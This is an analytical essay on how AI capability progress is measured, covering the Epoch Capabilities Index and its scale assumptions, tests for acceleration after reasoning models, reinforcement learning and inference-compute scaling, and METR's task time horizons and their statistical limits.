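Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they cannot have practised. If their scores still followed the general factor, the case for a deep ability would be much stronger. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual. Tests also attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, so anyone who looks only at well-known new benchmarks will overestimate how common exceptions to the general factor are.

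Psychologists use the common factor in people's test scores to predict success at school and work, but that factor describes how people differ. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) expects that intelligence tests given to models, or AI benchmarks given to people, would still be somewhat informative, but much less so. A high score on the models' common factor is therefore poor evidence that a model has the abilities of a person with the same test results.

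### Does "faster progress" depend on the scale?

Even if a single general factor explained performance in every domain, measuring how fast it grew would require a scale with equal intervals. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and it interprets changes in the trend's slope as faster or slower progress. Lewis argues that neither the ECI nor any other measure of AI capability has been shown to have equal intervals. A scale can rank models correctly without them. Degrees Celsius are equal intervals, so it makes sense to say that a room warmed twice as much this hour as last. Exam marks aren't, so a rise from four to six out of ten may not represent the same improvement in mathematics as a rise from six to eight.

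Benchmark scores alone cannot show whether ability is rising steadily or accelerating. Suppose each benchmark has a curve that turns ability into a score. If we cube every ability and change every curve to take the cube root first, every predicted score stays the same. But three models with abilities 1, 2 and 3 now have abilities 1, 8 and 27, so steady progress has become accelerating progress. The ECI fixes the scale only by assuming that all benchmarks have the same logistic curve, shifted and stretched. Under that assumption, going from 50% to 88% counts as twice as much progress as going from 27% to 50% in every subject. Lewis doubts that all benchmarks share this curve.

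METR's task lengths give a real case. The relationship that Ho and colleagues fitted, on their original scale, was:

task length in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Abilities of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 correspond to task lengths of about 16, 34 and 72 minutes, so the same three models show steady progress on a chart of ability but accelerating progress on a chart of task length. Treating task length as capability itself leads to strange results. Lewis notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a task length of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719, so a single version update would count as a bigger advance than the entire previous history of AI.

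Lewis concedes that the exact shape of the curve makes little practical difference to the overall pattern in the ECI. Ho and colleagues' data fit a clipped straight line about as well as a logistic curve, and the ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order. The choice of benchmarks is a more serious problem. Researchers design new benchmarks to tell current models apart, and from 2024 many of them tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onward had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. Part of the acceleration in 2024 might therefore come from the change in benchmarks. Lewis calls this far from conclusive, since the slopes would look the same if the new benchmarks were just better at telling models apart and the method had correctly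 accounted for that.

Much of what forecasters want to know does not require a scale with equal intervals. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best openly downloadable model for cybersecurity was as capable as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. That lag depends only on the models' order and dates, so cubing every score would not change it. Rates of progress can also be compared if they cover the same stretch of the scale. If one series of models takes 16 months to get from GPT-4's level to some higher level and another takes eight, the second is twice as fast over that stretch on any scale that keeps the models in the same order.

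Extrapolation depends on the scale, but a forecaster can test the choice of scale against later results. Suppose ability is measured as 1, 2 and 3 in three successive years, and we want to predict when it will reach 5. Extending the straight line gives year 5. If the scores are cubed, the target becomes 125, and extending the latest rise of 19 a year gives a date just after the start of year 8. We can then see which prediction was closer. Epoch AI ran a similar test on eight kinds of curve, fitting each to earlier results and scoring it on later ones, mainly up to six months ahead. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did best on the three measures that had accelerated, although several other curves came close.

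Physicists had similar trouble measuring temperature. In a comment on Lewis's essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, one reader points out that thermometers built on different physical effects agree only at the points where their makers calibrate them to agree. The reader argues that scientists and engineers manage by listing the outcomes they care about and the things they can measure, then continually checking whether the measurements predict the outcomes. For AI, that would mean asking how well the ECI predicts success at particular jobs, rather than whether each point represents the same amount of intelligence.

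None of this resolves the objection to the choice of benchmarks, because a new mixture of tests can change the models' ranking as well as the gaps between them. Giving old and new models the same varied tests over a long period would solve this problem. However, few existing benchmarks are both easy enough to measure a 2023 model's abilities and hard enough to challenge a current model. Epoch calls this shortage the main limitation of its own study of acceleration.

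## How have language models' abilities grown since GPT-3, and what changed the pace?

Since 2020, language models have gone from solving short exercises to producing proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades. Most of the early gains came from larger pretraining runs. From 2024, developers relied increasingly on reinforcement learning and inference compute, and the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began to rise about twice as fast.

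### From GPT-3 to the proofs of 2026

OpenAI's GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given a few English words with their French translations, then another English word, it would usually continue with the French translation, although nobody had trained it as a translator and its parameters did not change. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reported that GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions in a general-knowledge quiz without examples and 71.2% with them. The improvement over GPT-2 came from size, as GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters.

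GPT-3 was awkward to use because it only continued text. OpenAI then used human ratings to train it to follow instructions. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues found that raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way over the original, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used the same approach to train ChatGPT, which it released later that year.

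GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and passed many professional and academic exams. OpenAI put its score on a simulated bar exam around the top 10% of test takers, where GPT-3.5 had been around the bottom 10%. GPT-4's percentile was inflated because the comparison group included many people retaking the exam after failing. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, put it below the 69th percentile of a more typical group, still a large advance on GPT-3.5. Pretraining was again the main driver. By the 6 × N × D rule, training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is nearly 70 times that.

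The frontier then hardly moved for about a year, while GPT-4 topped the ECI. According to Epoch AI, the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first o1 models, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o.

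Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek help separate the effect of this training from that of pretraining. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained model as its ordinary assistant, V3. In data that Epoch AI collected in September 2026, V3 has an ECI of 133.1, and R1, released less than four weeks after V3, has 139.7. The best non-reasoning models took about a year to gain that much. GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025 without such training, scored 137.6, below the 142.7 of o1, which came out two months earlier.

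In 2025, developers extended reinforcement learning to agents that use tools. They rewarded models for finishing jobs that required many actions, such as finding a fault in a program, changing the code and running the tests. In August 2024, GPT-4o solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved 77%, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*. Better software around the models accounts for some of the gain, but reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks was probably the main cause.

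In 2026 the gains in mathematics became startling. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored under 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and its successor Claude Fable 5 reached 88% in June, as The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports. Models also began to settle questions that nobody had answered:

- In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).
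- In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson described them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).
- In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

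This stage is harder to attribute to a single cause. Developers kept expanding reinforcement learning, but pretraining also began to improve much faster in 2026, at least at OpenAI.

### How Epoch AI tested for an acceleration

Determining whether progress sped up requires a single measure that covers several years, rather than a list of milestones, because each generation of models faced different tests. Epoch AI found dramatic improvements both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but it measured each jump on the benchmarks that people cared about at the time.

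In its April 2026 study of acceleration, Epoch AI used four such series. They were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's task lengths, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, which tests machine-learning code under tight limits. To each series it fitted eight curves, where y is the score, t is time and the other letters are fitted constants:

| Curve | Formula | How progress behaves |
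|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two independent lines | Reasoning models can start higher and rise at a different rate |
| Piecewise line | One line, with a break if the data justify it | The pace changes at one date |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Speeds up very gradually |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Speeds up steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t0)^p, with p above 1 | Speeds up, depending on p |
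| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Speeds up in proportion to what it has gained |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t0 − t) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

A curve with more constants can nearly always fit the data more closely, so a close fit proves little. Epoch therefore used expanding-window validation. For the ECI, it fitted every curve to a first window of results ending in June 2024 and measured how far each curve missed the later results. It then added one more result to the window, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the data. The main score was the typical error over the six months after each window.

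Two independent trend lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best predictions on the ECI, METR's task lengths and the mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. A single line gave the best predictions on WeirdML V2. The conclusions held when Epoch changed which models it counted, for instance by using every major release instead of only record-setting ones.

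Epoch also tested whether the top-ranked curve would stay on top by leaving out some results and ranking the curves again. Several other accelerating curves ranked first often enough that Epoch would not commit to a precise growth rate. This uncertainty matters for long forecasts because the straight lines and the hyperbola can agree over six months but diverge without limit over five years.

The three series that sped up are not independent evidence either, because all of them rely on mathematics and programming. Lewis also suggests that the ECI and METR's task lengths may share a measurement artefact. I doubt that an artefact explains the whole change, given how far R1 outscored V3, but it could have exaggerated it.

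The winning curve also benefits from hindsight, because Epoch drew the second line knowing that reasoning models had appeared and which models they were. A forecaster in June 2024 had no data for that line and no reason to draw it.

### Why Epoch's growth rates differ

Epoch AI found in its September 2026 data that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. An earlier Epoch AI analysis gave rates of about 15 and 8 points a year, and dated the change in pace to five months before o1's release.

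| | Earlier analysis | September 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the frontier models | December 2021 to December 2025 | March 2023 to June 2026 |
| Shape | Two lines that must meet | Two separate lines |
| What divides the lines | The date that fits best, 8 April 2024 | Whether a model is a reasoning model |
| Slower rate | 8.3 points a year | 6 points a year |
| Faster rate | 15.5 points a year | 14 points a year |

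The starting date explains much of the difference in the slower rate. The earlier analysis includes the run-up to GPT-4, when its frontier score rose from 109 for Google's GLaM in December 2021 to 126 for GPT-4 fifteen months later, or about 13 points a year. The later analysis starts with GPT-4, so it begins with the flat year. The early scores are too uncertain to establish that progress before GPT-4 was nearly as fast as it is now and that the slow stretch in between was the exception, since GLaM's 90% interval runs from 89 to 116. But they do show how much the measured acceleration depends on the starting date.

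The April date may result from requiring the lines to meet. In the September data, the fitted line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the other line on the day of o1-mini's release. Extended backwards, it crosses the other line in early February 2024. A method that cannot represent a jump has to start the steeper climb before the jump, so an April date is compatible with a change that came in September. The date in the earlier analysis was also uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

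Some of the change may have come earlier. A commenter in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suggests that developers were already using reinforcement learning on checkable tasks before they trained models to produce long reasoning, and points to the programming skill of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. The ECI data offer some support, since the best non-reasoning score rose from 127.6 to 137.6 between April 2024 and February 2025, or about 11 points a year. The average of 6 points a year covers a flat year followed by a fairly quick one.

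### How reinforcement learning scales

Loss cannot measure what reinforcement learning achieves, so researchers track the pass rate, the share of attempts at held-out problems that succeed.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time finding out how the pass rate grows. They fitted this S-shaped curve:

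R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the pass rate before training, and C is the compute used for training. A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches as compute increases. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from R0 to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60%, B is 1 and Cmid is 1,000 chip-hours. The pass rate is then 24% after 100 chip-hours, 40% after 1,000, 56% after 10,000 and just under 60% after 100,000. The last tenfold increase takes 90,000 more chip-hours and raises the pass rate by only three or four points.

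The curve predicts well for a given recipe. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and the results over the next 50,000 closely followed the extrapolation. This only tested the curve over a doubling of compute. The test problems also resembled the training problems, so the result doesn't show how such training affects performance on other tasks.

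They also found that some design choices only make training faster, while others change the ceiling on performance. Doing the arithmetic in the network's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A recipe that looks better in a short run can have a lower ceiling, so a developer who relies on short runs may pick the wrong one. A larger pretrained model beat the smaller one's result with about a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

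This fits the view of OpenAI's chief scientist, who argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that the later methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining. If so, an S-curve that has flattened for one pretrained model can start again at a higher level with a better one. A forecaster who fits the curve to a current model therefore learns little about where a future model's curve will flatten.

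### What longer reasoning buys, and what it costs

Inference compute raises accuracy in two ways. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, which gives it room to try an approach, find a mistake and start again, or it can make many separate attempts and submit the most promising. OpenAI's charts for o1 showed accuracy on AIME rising roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the compute, so each equal gain multiplied the cost. Its results for repeated attempts show the same problem:

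| Attempts per problem | How o1's answer was chosen | AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The only answer | 74% |
| 64 | The most common answer | 83% |
| 1,000 | A trained scoring model ranked the answers | 93% |

Making 64 attempts instead of one used about 64 times as much compute and removed about a third of the errors. In December 2024, ARC Prize reported a similar tradeoff for OpenAI's o3, which scored 75.7% on the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles and 87.5% with 172 times the compute.

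A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, but pays for longer reasoning with every answer. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, estimated from OpenAI's charts that going from about 20% to 80% on the AIME math exam took either around 100 times more inference compute or around 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning. By those figures, reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to raise accuracy, although it also makes models able to use long reasoning.

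However, the cost of any fixed level of performance has fallen quickly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the price of a given level of performance is dropping faster for AI than it did for any earlier transformative technology. A month later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on a general index at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). So a score that takes a lot of expensive reasoning this year may be affordable next year, though new records can still be expensive when they are set.

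### Was the speed-up a one-time gain?

Ord and others argued that much of the faster progress could not last. When developers began to use reinforcement learning on reasoning, it took up a tiny part of the training budget, and they could multiply it by ten almost for free. That stops once it costs about as much as pretraining:

| Reinforcement learning compute, as a share of pretraining | Rise in total training compute when it grows tenfold |
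|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 100% | 450% |

Developers seem to have moved down this table quickly. Epoch AI's data notes put reinforcement learning's share at about 10% for o3 in April 2025 and between 10% and 100% for xAI's Grok 4 three months later. If the share stops rising, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* concluded that the catch-up would be a one-time shift, moving the older, slower trend forward by less than a year.

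Ord argued similarly that longer reasoning had supplied most of the recent gains and that the hourly cost of some AI agents was already approaching that of people. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disagrees. In a comment there, a reader suggests checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they complete. A model that completes tasks twice as long for twice the money costs no more per hour of human work than its predecessor.

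The argument seems arithmetically right to me, but it has been a poor forecast for 2026. The best score on Epoch AI's index (ECI) was 155 at the end of 2025 and is now 173. At the old pace of 6 points a year, it would have reached about 161 by mid-November 2026. The line that Epoch AI fitted to reasoning models up to June 2026 reaches 168 by then, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174.

That comparison is slightly unfair because Epoch changed how it calculates the index between the two measurements. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new method. Claude Opus 4.5 now scores 152, up from 150 in the September data, while Gemini 3 Pro's score did not change. Even if we subtract two or three points, the result is on or above the fast line and far from the slow one. METR's task lengths were still doubling about every 3.6 months, according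 to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 2026).

Unreleased models show no sign of a slowdown either. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, points out that an internal Anthropic model scored 186.3 on the company's own version of the ECI (which uses a different scale from Epoch's), compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2. That gain is about the same as the one between two earlier releases, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

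The argument could still hold if companies made the one-time gain at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist splits the ECI by company and finds that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no change in pace that year. Their pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up and took the lead. On this reading, the industry's fast pace comes from two companies making the same one-time gain in turn, and it could still end in 2027.

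The other possibility is that a new source of progress changed the pace. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its pretrained models on a held-out sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) took the data as evidence against the common view that pretraining was reaching its limits. The data come from one company and one kind of text, so some of the drop could reflect a greater emphasis on code.

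Oddly, the loss data and the ECI did not speed up together. When the ECI sped up in 2024, OpenAI's loss kept falling at its old, slow rate, as we would expect if the gain came from training after pretraining. When the loss began to fall sharply in 2026, the ECI stayed near its existing trend. Perhaps the gains from reinforcement learning were indeed running out and better pretraining made up for them. The timing fits, but nobody outside the companies can check this, and the ECI is probably too noisy to show a change of slope within a few months.

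Larger training runs could also explain the faster pace. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, raised the possibility that a strong result in early 2026 came from an unusually large increase in training compute that could not continue. Size is probably not the explanation at Anthropic, at least. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, had disclosed that most Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, yet it has an ECI of 147, while every Claude model of 2026 in Epoch's September data has at least 152.

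### What the early scaling laws could not foresee

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were built from the same pretrained model, so the Chinchilla formula predicts no difference between them. Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws and is now at Anthropic, still recommends using loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he notes that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Even with perfect knowledge of the scaling laws and all future budgets, a forecaster in 2022 would therefore have missed the shift to reinforcement learning that made capabilities grow faster from 2024.

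Scaling laws are little better at predicting the pace of pretraining itself, because their constants describe one training recipe and developers keep changing it. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarises a post in which OpenAI gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI predicts further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Loss would take almost three years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the 2022 to 2025 rate, but less than five months at the rate since February 2026.

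## What does the length of the tasks that AI agents complete show?

Benchmark scores have no natural unit, so an employer who hears that a model gained ten points on the Epoch Capabilities Index can't work out which jobs it can now do. METR instead measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. The task lengths mentioned earlier are what METR calls 50% time horizons, because an agent completes tasks of that length about half the time. Forecasters rely heavily on this measure. Even *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in Transformer, notes that the AI Futures Project called METR's tasks the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

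### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person from about a second to about 30 hours. Picking out the shell script from a list of four files takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a program to convert one data format to another takes 56 minutes. Rewriting a financial tool to run 30 times faster on graphics chips takes eight hours.

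The measurement has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another four hours, the length is two hours. If nobody succeeds, a researcher estimates the length.
2. AI agents attempt the same tasks with the same instructions and tools, about eight times each. A program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
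3. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time. Tasks from large groups of similar ones get less weight.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve has this form:

P = σ(β(log2 h − log2 t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

P is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and h is the agent's 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because of the logarithms, going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from eight to sixteen.

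For example, an agent with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would have an 80% chance of success on a task of about 48 minutes. For an 80% chance, the expression inside σ must equal ln 4, or about 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, and four hours halved 2.31 times is about 48 minutes. By the same formula, the agent would succeed on 77% of one-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks.

That fivefold gap is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, although the gap was about fourfold for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model they tested, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

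### What a 50% horizon means in practice

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent works for four hours.

An agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on four-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So when an agent fails a task near its horizon, running it again may not help.

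METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, the first author of the original paper, describes the measure's limits. One is that people can't simply delegate every task shorter than the 50% horizon, because some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. In the worked example, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 70 seconds. That figure is nearly worthless, because measuring it properly would take around 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score 99% at any length, so every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

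### From seven months to less than four

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The seven-month doubling time mentioned earlier comes from this line, which gives an estimate of 212 days with a 95% interval from 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost exactly the same rate.

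In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a larger set of 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2019 did not change, but the recent pace looked faster than before. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thought the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

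The more recent figure of 3.6 months comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In their November results, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The update also included tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on those (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

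| Published | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days |
| March 2025 | 2024 onwards | 104 days |
| January 2026 | 2019 onwards | 196 days |
| January 2026 | 2023 onwards | 131 days |
| January 2026 | 2024 onwards | 89 days |
| November 2026 | Current pace | about 110 days |

The original paper already reported a doubling time close to the present one (second row), but it rested on six models, and Kwa and colleagues had much less confidence in it than in the long-run trend. They had added tasks of under a minute largely to measure older models and fit a longer trend line. Fitting the longer line was statistically sensible, but it averaged the faster recent pace with five slower years.

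### How sensitive the extrapolation is

Suppose a model has a horizon of 27 hours today. Where the trend goes next depends almost entirely on which doubling time a forecaster picks:

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | Time to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 270 hours | 2,700 hours | 9 months |
| 131 days | 190 hours | 1,300 hours | 11 months |
| 7 months | 90 hours | 290 hours | 18 months |

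(A person who works full time puts in about 167 hours a month.)

Errors in the starting horizon matter much less than errors in the doubling time. If the true horizon is half of 27 hours, each date in the last column comes one doubling time later. Kwa and colleagues illustrated the difference with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. At the old pace, a model would reach a month-long horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving o1's horizon would delay that by 0.6 years, while doubling the time each doubling takes would delay it by 4.8 years.

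The shape of the curve is a further problem. A system that could complete every task human experts can, however long, with at least 50% success would have an infinite 50% horizon, so the line would have to bend upwards before anyone built one. Even a slight bend makes a large difference. For example, if a 27-hour horizon first doubles in 3.6 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after three years. If every doubling takes 3.6 months instead, the horizon is about 28,000 hours by then, and if each takes 10% longer than the one before, it is about 4,200 hours.

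Kwa points out that the AI Futures Project's forecast has a setting of this kind, and that changing it can move the arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. METR responds to questions about the curve's shape by saying that an exponential fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that the measurements can't settle which curve models are on. Over the first three or four doublings, a 10% change per doubling shifts the dates by a month or two at first and by only a few months later, which is less than the uncertainty on a single model's horizon.

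### Too few long tasks

That uncertainty has grown as models have improved, because METR has few tasks near the limit of what the models can do. In 2025, the leading models had horizons between one and four hours, but only 14 of METR's tasks were that long, according to *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025). The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could have raised its models' horizons by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to.

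Replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors said the team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, because good tasks are expensive. There were enough tasks to establish a trend across models whose time horizons differ by a factor of thousands, but too few to measure a single new model's horizon accurately.

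The January 2026 update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but none took longer than about 30 hours. A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 scored near the top of this range, with a 12-hour horizon and a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that the 12-hour estimate depended heavily on which tasks were included. When METR left out the tasks whose contents were public, the estimate fell to a little over seven hours. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of long machine-learning problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these, which the previous model had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, so the improvement probably reflected real ability on an unusual kind of problem.

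A stranger result came from pretending that Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This is a better record than the real one, yet it lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine. The reason is that one slope has to serve for the whole curve. A few careless failures on easy tasks flatten it, and a flatter curve takes longer to come down to 50%. With no tasks beyond 30 hours, nothing at the other end corrects this. (The 80% horizon almost doubled, as one would expect of a more reliable agent.)

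By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It responded with harder tasks in the November update, and the 27-hour figure depends on them. That figure therefore shouldn't go on the same line as the earlier points without some allowance for the change of tasks.

### How long do the tasks take people?

The vertical axis of METR's chart shows how long tasks take people, but many of these times are rough estimates for the longest tasks. METR had people's times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Its analysis suggests that 80% of the time, a single person's time is within a factor of three of the true length, and a researcher's estimate is within a factor of four.

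These errors don't simply cancel out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones that somebody overestimated. METR tried to correct for this and found that the 50% horizons of the best models might fall by about 30%, though anything from no change to a 60% cut was possible. A simpler check, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered them by only 10% to 15%.

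Counting failed attempts moves the estimates in the other direction. If a person gives up on a task after six hours, that is some evidence that it takes more than six hours, but METR's averages count only the people who finished. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in November, accounting for this and other uncertainties. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

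However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error in today's horizon shifts the projected date of any later milestone by a little over four months.

An error that grows with task length is more serious. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-hour tasks but double the true times for 16-hour tasks. A measured rise from one hour to 16 would actually be a rise from one to eight, which is three doublings instead of four. If it took 16 months, the doubling time would be 5.3 months instead of four. Kwa reports that a colleague, Tom Cunningham, raised this worry about the apparent speed-up in 2025, because people haven't timed most of the long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not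 test a related possibility, that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, and has asked METR for the data.

### Newcomers and tidy tasks

The contractors METR hires are well qualified, but they start each task unfamiliar with it. METR once compared them with the staff who maintained its internal software, using five real issues from that software. The contractors took between five and 18 times as long. Agents performed as METR's curves predicted when task length was based on the contractors' times, but worse than predicted when it was based on the maintainers' times.

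If the same ratio held more widely, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take somebody who already knew the project between 1.5 and 5.5 hours. Five issues are far too few to establish the ratio, but it is unsurprising that people who know a project work faster. METR accepts this point and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, a program scores them, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and they involve no negotiation. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation was new or resources were limited. They found an average of 3.2 per task and no more than eight in any, but thought that writing a good research paper would involve between nine and 15.

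Each additional kind of messiness lowered agents' success rate by about eight percentage points, after adjusting for task length. But success rates rose just as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. This suggests that progress on messy tasks has not stalled, though it is weaker evidence about research papers, which are messier than anything in the set.

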